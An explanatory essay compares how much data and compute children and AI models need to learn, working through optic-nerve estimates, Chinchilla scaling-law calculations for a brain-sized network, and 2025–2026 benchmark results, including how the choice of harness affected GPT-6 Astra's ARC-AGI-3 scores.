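Popular versions of this comparison go out of date quickly. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* states that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to learn language. At 4.5 million words a year, that is about 410 billion words, close to the size of GPT-3's training set, which Frank puts at 500 billion tokens. A child would need nearly 7 million years to hear as many words as the newer Llama 4 Scout was trained on.

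### Signals from the eyes

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 talk at Harvard that a small child has already had more data than a language model. The LessWrong post reproduces his arithmetic. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about 2 million fibres between them. LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes per second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

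2e6 fibres × 10 bytes/s × 5.8e7 seconds ≈ 1.15e15 bytes, or 1.15 petabytes

A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. By this count, a four-year-old has seen about 57 times that much data.

LeCun's figure of 10 bytes (80 bits) per second per fibre is too high. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed moving natural scenes to guinea-pig retinas and recorded from seven types of ganglion cell, the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. They found averages of 6 to 13 bits per second. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) LeCun's figure is close to what a fibre could carry if strong stimuli kept it firing at 50 spikes per second, the rate Zheng and Meister (2024) use in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* to calculate the optic nerve's capacity. He therefore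 seems to have counted roughly what the nerve could carry at full use, rather than what it carries when an animal sees ordinary scenes.

Other measurements support a value near 10. According to *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*, the median in awake mice is 7.5 bits per second per cell. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review, lists values from about 2 for rabbit cells shown flashing spots to 21 for one group of guinea-pig cells. All of these measurements come from animals, and applying them to people assumes that human cells behave similarly and that neighbouring fibres carry different information.

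The LessWrong post makes two further corrections. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20% instead of doubling the total. Training sets have also grown since LeCun's talk. For a 12-year-old, who has been awake for about 2e8 seconds, the calculation becomes:

1e6 fibres × 10 bits/s × 1.2 × 2e8 seconds = 2.4e15 bits, or 300 terabytes

The largest open training set, 40 trillion tokens, takes up 80 terabytes on disk. But English text is predictable and has only about one bit of information per character, or four per token, so the whole set contains about 1.6e14 bits of information. The child's eyes have sent the brain 15 times that many bits.

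This surplus depends on measuring visual input at the optic nerve. *The restless brain* gives a lower estimate of 1e6 bits per second leaving the retina, which would make the child's visual input about equal to the text. It estimates that only 1e4 bits per second reach layer IV of the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes enter the cortex. Over the same 12 years, that rate gives 80 times less data than the text.

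### Information that changes behaviour

Zheng and Meister instead count the information a person uses in choosing what to do. Their example is a typist who copies 120 words a minute. At five characters a word and one bit per character, the typist handles 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that hitting a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while hitting the same key harder does not.

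The rate is low even when finger speed doesn't limit it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a record-holder who inspected it for 5.5 seconds took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The rate is 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 10 for professional StarCraft, and 28 to 45 for reading. At 10 bits per second, a person who learned day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

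People may also learn from things they never consciously notice, but Zheng and Meister argue that this can add little information. They cite an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw orientations across perhaps 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if the brain learned this change perfectly, it acquired only log2(180/40), or about two bits. The same statistics hold across the whole field of view, so the brain doesn't need to learn them separately for each point.

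This argument is good for edges and colours, but those are only the simplest things a child learns by looking. Children also learn what thousands of objects look like and how they behave, and nobody has made a comparable calculation for that. The 10-bit figure is also not quite comparable with the size of a training set, since a model does not retain or use everything in its text. The figure is best read as a low estimate.

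The table applies each count to a 12-year-old and compares it with the 1.6e14 bits in 40 trillion tokens of text.

| Count | Bits by age 12 | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cone cells in one eye | 3e17 | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's rate | 3e16 | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves, corrected rate | 2.4e15 | 15 times as much |
| Output of the retina, lower estimate | 2e14 | about the same |
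| Signals reaching layer IV | 2e12 | 80 times less |
| Information that changes behaviour | 2e9 | 80,000 times less |
| 100 million words | 5e8 | 300,000 times less |

The number of raw bits from the eyes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that most sensory input is redundant, as when a person sits in a room looking at a screen. Image models can represent a picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and small models easily learn to do this.

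Tokens are a fairer unit, because a model that handles both text and pictures uses them for both. If a child took in one new picture of 500 tokens every waking second, the total by age 12 would be 1e11 tokens. Patel similarly estimates tens to hundreds of billions for all the senses up to adulthood. At ten pictures a second, about as fast as people can recognise them, the total would be 1e12. A child would need to see 400 new pictures a second to reach the model's 40 trillion tokens, although the LessWrong post claims that the sensory stream would match or exceed a frontier training set even in tokens. With pictures counted this way, the model has had 40 to 400 times as much data as the child, a much smaller gap than the count of words gives.

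### Blind and deafblind people

If sensory data explained why people need so few words, people who get much less of it should be less capable. Byrnes estimates, from memory, that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory. But he argues that people blind from birth are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else except at tasks that need sight, and that the same is true of deafblind people. Patel makes the same argument. Gwern qualifies it by saying that deaf or blind people can do much worse on language tasks, though their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) often remains normal.

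None of the three cites a study for this claim. It is most secure for blindness alone, since many people blind from birth complete ordinary schooling and have demanding careers. Deafblindness is harder to judge. Helen Keller, the best-known case, graduated from Radcliffe College, but she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. People deafblind from birth often have other medical conditions that affect development, so a poor outcome would not show that missing sensory data was the cause.

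Estimates also differ on how much blindness reduces a child's data. If Byrnes is right that vision supplies 99% of it, a blind 12-year-old has received about 2.4e13 bits, roughly a seventh as much as the text, whereas a sighted child has received 15 times as much as the text. The LessWrong post supposes instead that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together supply as much data as vision. A blind child would then still have received 15 times as much as the text. Byrnes concedes that the method of calculation is controversial.

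A deaf child whose parents don't sign may have very little access to language in the first years of life, despite seeing normally. Adults who first learned a sign language late in childhood tend to understand its grammar less well than people who signed from birth, even after decades of use. By contrast, a blind child who hears speech from birth misses most of the visual data but none of the spoken language. If Byrnes's percentages are even roughly right, losing nearly all the sensory bits can do less harm to language than missing a few tens of millions of words early in childhood. But children who get language late also go years without much conversation, so the missing words alone may not account for the harm.

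Deaf people with early access to sign language are a problem for the view that the number of words is critical. Patel argues that people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens and still develop full general intelligence. However, he gives no count of signs, and a fluent conversation in sign language conveys about as much as a spoken one.

Sensory data could still matter, because blind and deafblind children have touch and movement. They handle objects, drop them, bump into furniture, and learn what their actions do. According to the LessWrong post, children learn most of what a word means without language and attach the word afterwards, while a text-only model has to infer meanings from which words occur together. A blind child can learn what "heavy" or "behind" means by touching things and moving around. So the evidence from blindness counts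 against the quantity of visual data as an explanation, but it does not show that a child could learn as much from words alone.

### Images, video and driving

Frontier models now learn from images and video as well as text, and Byrnes points out that anyone who counts a sighted child's visual data should count this data too. He doesn't know how many bytes it would add, but guesses a lot. If so, it reduces or removes the child's 15-fold surplus.

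It is also unclear how much sensory data helps. Gwern found in 2024 and 2025 that adding images had not greatly changed how quickly models improve with scale, and that language models already know a good deal about the visual world. Training on robot data had shown no benefit on other tasks, while robots had benefited from models trained on text. These results give no sign that text models lack something major that sight would supply, though developers may have used the wrong kind of sensory data or too little of it.

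People and self-driving software both learn to drive mainly from seeing and acting. Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. He says that even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience are included, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. The LessWrong post reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, and that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously on public roads. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours for Tesla and 7 million for Waymo. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours, so Tesla's total is about 3,600 times as large and Waymo's about 70 times. Tesla's total is within Patel's range, but Waymo's road miles fall well below it. However, Waymo has also trained its software on billions of simulated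 miles, and a company need not use every mile its cars drive.

Simulated experience also makes it harder to count the data used to learn games. AlphaStar learned StarCraft from about 18 years of recorded human games and then roughly 13,300 years of play against itself, while a person can become competitive in well under a year. Someone measuring how much a system must observe of the outside world might leave out the self-play. Byrnes would count it when comparing AI with people, because a person who rehearses a game in their head could have spent that time taking in something new. A count of a child's waking hours already includes time spent daydreaming and remembering.

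### Data that learners choose

A child may also learn more than a model from the same number of words. A child can ask about whatever is confusing and try out a word to see how people respond. During its first stage of training, a language model gets text that somebody else collected, most of it unrelated to the model's current mistakes. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that people can seek out exactly the information they lack. Lancaster University describes infants crawling towards new toys and pointing at things that interest them. Frank notes that adults often simplify what they say to children.

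The Denver recordings give an idea of how much of this feedback children get. By their second birthday, children took part in about 500 exchanges with adults a day, or 180,000 a year. The number of exchanges accounted for 9 to 14% of the differences in children's scores on tests of language and cognitive development, while the number of adult words accounted for at most 8%. This fits the idea that children learn more from a word in conversation than from an overheard one. But children who already talk well probably start more conversations, and the recorder picks up the child's voice better than an adult's, so the difference is weak evidence about what causes learning.

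In theory, choosing one's own data could improve efficiency enough to explain the entire gap. Gwern doubts that it does, because children's choices look poor. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random, where an adult would be more methodical. As a child, Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit of a video game to hear the sound it made. Nobody has shown that such repetition teaches enough to replace trillions of tokens, though it may teach a small child something an adult can't see. According to the LessWrong post, carefully ordered lessons probably don't matter much either, since most of what a child learns follows no curriculum.

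Models get some of the same advantage late in training, when they learn from their own checked attempts at a task. But they still need far more attempts at each problem than a student does, so correction alone does not explain why people need so little practice. People may also gain from choosing what to practise next.

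## Predicting what current methods would reach with a brain's resources

The second version of the argument depends on what current methods would achieve with a brain's size, compute and input. Researchers usually predict this by extrapolating from the scaling law in the 2022 Chinchilla study.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with this formula:

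L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

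A model with loss L typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^-L, so a loss of 2 corresponds to about 14% and a loss of 3.7 to about 2.5%.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, because each parameter needs two FLOP per token to run the network and roughly four more to work out how to adjust it. Hoffmann's team concluded that, as compute budgets increase, model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on far less text.

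The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart and found that the formula did not fit them well. The original authors confirmed that one cause was their fitting program stopping too early. They had also rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected constants give a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the published ones give about 70, which contradicts the original study's other results.

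| Constant | Original fit, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

### A brain-sized network

Suppose the network has 1e14 parameters, one for each synapse on a low count. If it learns only from the 200 million tokens a person hears and reads, the corrected fit gives:

L = 1.817 + 482/(1e14)^0.3478 + 2085/(2e8)^0.3658 = 1.817 + 0.007 + 1.917 = 3.74

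The network is so large that its limited size adds almost nothing to the loss, and nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the lack of data. The table repeats the calculation for two counts of what a child has seen by age 12. Counting one picture a second gives 1e11 tokens, and counting the 2.4e15 bits from the eyes gives 6e14 tokens, at four bits per token.

| What counts as data | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit | Training compute, FLOP |
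|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 2e8 | 3.47 | 3.74 | 1.2e23 |
| One picture a second | 1e11 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 6e25 |
| Retinal information, counted as text | 6e14 | 1.73 | 1.83 | 3.6e29 |

Trained on words alone, the network would be a very poor model. By the same formula, a network with 70 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, the bottom of the study's range, reaches a loss of 3.31 with about a fifty-thousandth of the compute. People learn far more from their 200 million tokens than the brain-sized network would. If words are the right measure of a person's data, current methods would not produce anything close to a superhuman system, and the second version of the argument fails.

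With one picture a second, the predicted loss is almost the same as the 2.01 that the law gives for a model with GPT-3's size and training data. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Guessing gives 25%, and Hoffmann and colleagues quote 34.5% for the average human rater and 89.8% for experts. Such a model could be useful but would not be superhuman. Ten pictures a second would raise the data to 1e12 tokens and lower the predicted loss to 1.91, somewhat better than the 1.97 the law gives for Chinchilla.

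Only the retinal count supports the second version. Its predicted loss of 1.83 is very close to the floor of 1.82 and lower than that of any model in the study. It is also lower than the 1.86 the corrected law gives for the best use of Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP. It is possible, but not established, that a loss this low would make a system superhuman.

So the second version depends on a bit from the retina being as useful as a bit of text, which is hard to defend because visual input is so redundant. The law's constants also come from text, and the study doesn't show that a network would learn from retinal signals at the same rate.

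### The compute such a network would need

The retinal count also implies too much compute. Its training run would take 3.6e29 FLOP, which is 360,000 times the usual estimate of lifetime compute and 720 times what xAI used for Grok 4. Even training on one picture a second would take 60 times lifetime compute, though that is within the uncertainty about the brain, since Carlsmith's mechanistic range extends to 1e26 FLOP. The 3.6e29 FLOP for the full retinal count is far above that range.

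The second version supposes that a network could have the brain's size, compute and input together. An ordinary transformer can't, because it uses every parameter on every token. With 1e14 parameters, it would use up a budget of 1e24 FLOP after 1.7 billion tokens, and the corrected law predicts a loss of 2.71. For the best split of the same budget, about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens, the law predicts a loss of 1.96. Giving the network as many parameters as the brain has synapses therefore makes it much worse unless the compute budget also grows.

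The brain avoids this much computation because most of its synapses are idle at any given moment. Mixture-of-experts models similarly send each token through only part of the network. If an eighth of the parameters handled each token, training on the retinal count would take 4.5e28 FLOP, still 90 times Grok 4's compute. Much sparser networks would need less, but Hoffmann's team cites evidence that the gains from this design shrink as models get larger. The Chinchilla law describes networks that use all their parameters, so we can't use it to predict how well a network as sparse as the brain would learn.

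### How much data extra size can save

People who doubt that the brain has better algorithms often point to its size. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, so people may learn from so little text because they have so many synapses. Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as a well-balanced one.

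The law makes this easy to check. When a developer has divided a compute budget as well as possible, moving a little compute from size to data or back gains nothing. For the Chinchilla formula, that condition is:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The total loss above the floor E is then (1 + b/a) times the data term. If the network becomes infinitely large, its size term disappears, so the data term can grow by a factor of (1 + b/a) before the loss is back where it started. The data term shrinks as D^b, which means the amount of data can fall by this factor:

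(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

This is 2.05^2.73, or 7.1, with the corrected constants and 1.84^3.51, or 8.5, with the original ones. Patel's figure of 10 is higher than both, which slightly favors the other side. A brain-sized network would get most of the benefit. Under the corrected fit, it would need about 210 billion tokens to match Chinchilla instead of 1.4 trillion, but 210 billion is still a thousand times as many as a person hears and reads.

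Patel's calculation starts from a model with the best balance of size and data, but many real models are deliberately unbalanced. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text because it is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the scaling law, an infinitely large network could match its loss with 80 to 170 times less text, depending on the constants. If a frontier model with Patel's 5 trillion parameters read 20 trillion tokens, or 4 per parameter, an infinitely large network could match its loss with only 2.5 to 4 times less text.

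None of these savings brings the data needed close to a person's 200 million tokens. Even an infinite network would need 90 to 190 billion tokens to match the small Llama model, at least 450 times what a person hears and reads. The size argument therefore works only if sensory data count. Patel's estimate for all the senses, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, is in the right range to match the small Llama. But if Patel's argument from blind and deaf people is right, those tokens don't matter much, and size cannot explain the gap under this law.

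The result does not depend much on the choice of formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, propose a different law in which size and data interact:

L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

The outer exponent k changes the loss but not the balance between the two terms inside the brackets, so the expression for the saving stays the same. The fitted exponents give savings of 2.6 to 8.6 times. The ordinary Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same training runs, gives about 4 to 14 times.

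### Models trained with about a lifetime's compute

Developers have trained many models with roughly 1e24 FLOP, so we can see what current methods do with a brain's lifetime compute when text is plentiful. Chinchilla used 5.76e23 FLOP, a little over half that amount. In 2022 it scored 67.6% on MMLU, with more than 90% in four subjects, including international law and sociology.

Three years later, a similar amount of compute produced a much more capable model. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3.3 billion of them for each token. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens, so the main training run took about 7e23 FLOP. Before any further training, the model scored about 81% on MMLU. Alibaba reports that a July 2025 version, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 85% on AIME, a mathematics competition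 for strong American school students. It also scored 73% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which people with doctorates in the relevant subject get about 70%.

DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, is another example. DeepSeek built it on its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3e24 FLOP, about three times lifetime compute. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 scored 90.8% on MMLU, slightly above the expert average.

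These are exam results, and some of the questions may have been in the training text. The FLOP counts also leave out the later training in which the models learned to reason. Stronger models with similar budgets have probably appeared since, but developers often don't publish the numbers needed to calculate their compute.

Even so, the results make it seem unlikely that the brain gets thousands of times as much from each FLOP on tasks of this kind. They don't provide similar evidence against a large advantage in sample efficiency, because Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on 180,000 times as many tokens as a person reads. The brain could therefore be much more sample-efficient than current AI but little or no more compute-efficient.

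### Why the answer changes each year

The constants of the Chinchilla law describe the training methods of 2022 and are now out of date because algorithms have improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a nearly threefold reduction each year. More recent estimates from Epoch AI go up to about a sixfold reduction each year.

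Small differences in the rate of algorithmic progress compound into large ones within a few years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, 1e24 FLOP in 2026 would achieve what took 8e25 in 2022. If it improves sixfold, the same compute would achieve what took 1.3e27, more than twice what xAI used for Grok 4. A claim about what current methods could do with a brain's compute can therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand if it relies on a scaling law from four years earlier.

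The Chinchilla study was itself algorithmic progress, though it involved no new learning rule. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The 2024 paper calculates that switching to Chinchilla's better balance of data and parameters was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much compute for a model of GPT-2's size, and four times as much for one of PaLM's. Since the value of an improvement can depend on scale, a single yearly rate of progress is a simplification.

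Algorithmic progress also covers more than algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques. It lists an analysis that found reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. In November 2025, Epoch AI warned that the data and assumptions behind the debate about automated AI research were less reliable than most people realised.

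Patel doubts that much of this progress has made models learn more from each example. He thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. If he is right, several years of threefold or sixfold gains would have narrowed any gap in compute efficiency but left most of the gap in data efficiency.

There is a related dispute over distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model's compute looks low because it leaves out the training of the larger model, which is the source of much of what the smaller one learns. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B partly in this way. One of the larger Qwen 3 models that can serve as a teacher has 22 billion active parameters and took about 4.8e24 FLOP to train. Adding that training would raise the total for Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0.7 to 5.5 times lifetime compute. Distillation can also improve results substantially.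 In Alibaba's comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model did better at mathematics after distillation than after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and distillation took a tenth of the computing time.

Patel thinks distillation explains why open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface, but its developer's training tricks stay secret. If most of the progress came from these tricks, he argues, competitors would find it harder to catch up.

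This is a good reason not to measure algorithmic progress by how quickly small models improve. It applies less to the most capable models, since their developers have no stronger outside model to copy, although a company can distil from a larger model that it never releases. It is also unclear whether a comparison with people should include the teacher's compute. People learn from teachers and textbooks too, and nobody adds a textbook author's lifetime compute to the student's. A fair comparison would include the teachers' compute for both the model and the person, or for neither.

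### How far to trust the extrapolation

A network with 1e14 parameters is about 6,000 times as large as the largest one used to fit the Chinchilla law. A person's 200 million tokens are 1/25 of the smallest amount of text in that study, and the retinal count is 1,200 times the largest. A brain-sized network trained on a person's words would have two tokens for every million parameters, a ratio even further outside the study's range.

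The law is known to fail when models have very few training tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their main fit because the losses were far too high, in some cases 70% above those of models with similar compute. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, below 0.4, and the brain's ratio is 200,000 times lower than that.

Videau and colleagues found the same weakness in new training runs. The Chinchilla formula adds separate penalties for size and data, which implies that extra parameters improve a model by the same amount however much text it is trained on. In their data, increasing both together helped more than the formula predicts, and its errors were largest where size and data were most out of balance. Some of their runs used as few as 316 million tokens, not far from the number a person encounters, but none of the networks they used for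 fitting had more than 4.9 billion parameters.

Their losses come from different text, so we can't compare them directly with those in the table above, but we can compare the two formulas on the same runs. For a brain-sized network and 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 3.7 and theirs gives about 4.3. For 6e14 tokens, Chinchilla gives about 1.8 and theirs about 1.3. Under the newer formula, words alone therefore look even less sufficient and the retinal count looks better, so the choice between the two counts matters more.

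The loss floor is also uncertain. Videau's team stresses that none of its runs were large enough for the loss to level off, so the data don't show how much further it could fall. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares the Chinchilla law with the 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues, which has no floor. Under the formulas given there, both laws predict a loss of about 2.6 at 1e20 FLOP, a scale at which researchers have tested them. At 3.6e29 FLOP, the compute the second version needs for the retinal count, the Chinchilla law predicts 1.7 and the Kaplan law 0.9.

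The law also assumes that the model reads each text once. People reread books and go over memories, and a network could also reuse its data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) examines this kind of repetition. Lifetime compute would be enough for a network with 1e14 parameters to make about eight passes through a person's words. Repetition could therefore lower the 3.74 for words alone, but we can't use the single-pass formula to estimate by how much.

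Finally, the law predicts loss, but the argument is about ability. The corrected fit gives Gopher a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97, a difference of just over 1%, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The law also gives GPT-3 almost the same loss as Gopher, but Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%, probably in part because they were trained on different text. Models with a predicted loss of 2.02 could therefore differ considerably in ability. Loss is an even weaker guide to how models compare with people, who are worse than language models at predicting the next token but better at many other things.

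## Deciding whether current AI is below human level

The first version of the argument depends on the premise that current AI is not superhuman. In late 2026, that is true of some abilities and false of others, and for a single ability the answer can vary with the test and the people who take it.

### Predicting the next token

The most direct comparison is to have people predict the next token in a text, which is what developers first train a language model to do. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes two such experiments with text from web pages.

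In the first experiment, 60 people read random passages one token at a time, guessing each token before seeing it. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

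A first guess shows only which token a person thinks is likeliest, while a model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the right one. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In the second experiment, 54 people therefore compared two tokens at a time, one from the original text and one from a language model, and estimated how likely each was to be the original. In principle, such comparisons are enough to recover a probability:

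p(right token) = 1 / (r1 + r2 + r3 + ...)

Each r is the likelihood of one possible token divided by the likelihood of the right one, so the right token's own r is 1. Suppose a person thinks only two other tokens are possible, with r values of 0.5 and 0.25. The right token then has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. The researchers used GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, to pick out the tokens that matter most to the sum, so they didn't have to ask about all 50,000. People did worse than GPT-2 small on this measure too.

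The second result is less secure than the first. People had to choose from 11 fixed ratios, some found the scoring hard to understand, and a person who knows English well but judges probabilities badly would score poorly. The players also had little experience of how tokens divide up words. When the researchers counted only tokens that are whole words, the gap in the first experiment shrank considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may win partly because they store more general knowledge than people, and that they could still be poor at planning.

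Even so, small models such as GPT-2 were very probably better than people at this training task by 2022, although GPT-2 wrote far less coherent essays than most adults. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones.

### What counts as human level

"Human level" can mean the level of a typical adult, a trained professional, the best person in a field, or the best people in every field at once. These standards are far apart. For example, a model that scores 60% on the MMLU exam questions is well above the average human rater and well below the experts. For a single ability, the clearest usage is to call a system human-level if it does about as well as a trained person, and superhuman if it does better than the best individual. "Superhuman" on its own still means better than people at everything.

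Companies and researchers often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, and they define it differently. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). One relevant test would be GDPval, OpenAI's own collection of professional tasks, but OpenAI reported no result on it for Astra (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026).

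ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of general intelligence, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system that outperformed everyone at every job would still fall short if it had needed 100,000 times as much data as a human to learn them. Learning efficiency is reasonable to care about, but including it in the definition makes the first version of the argument circular, because the argument is supposed to show that the brain learns more efficiently. "Not superhuman" therefore has to refer to what AI can do, not how it learned to do it.

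### Tests where AI matches or beats experts

The clearest results are in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s.

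Results in medicine are also large, but the human baseline is weaker. In October 2026 Microsoft published new results for MAI-DxO, a system that starts from a short description of a patient, asks for information and test results, and revises its diagnosis as it goes. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that it was right in 83% of 304 complex cases from medical publications, while doctors with access to reference works were right in 36%. On a separate set of emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The doctors were generalists (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), and a specialist in the relevant disease might have done much better. The cases were also written exercises, and if a patient's file had no answer to a question, the software supplying the information could make one up. Microsoft has announced a study with real patients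 at a Boston hospital.

A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested whether models could find errors that researchers deliberately put into reports of clinical trials. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of them and that the weakest of the 15 models found more than half. In a 2008 study with the same papers, 607 human reviewers found 27%. But nobody asked those reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair for this reason, since a model keeps looking. The experiment is good evidence that AI can check papers thoroughly, but we can't conclude much from it about how thorough human reviewers could be with different instructions.

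### Learning unfamiliar games

All these tests may reward knowledge from training. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to avoid that. The player gets an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to discover the goal and the objects' behaviour by playing. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

GPT-6 Astra's result depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model has to write down whatever it wants to keep from earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, with the cost of a full run rounded here to the nearest $100:

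| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

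TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also admits that its own launch coverage, like that of many others, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol. OpenAI had found in July that two settings, one to retain reasoning and one to condense the history, tripled Sol's score.

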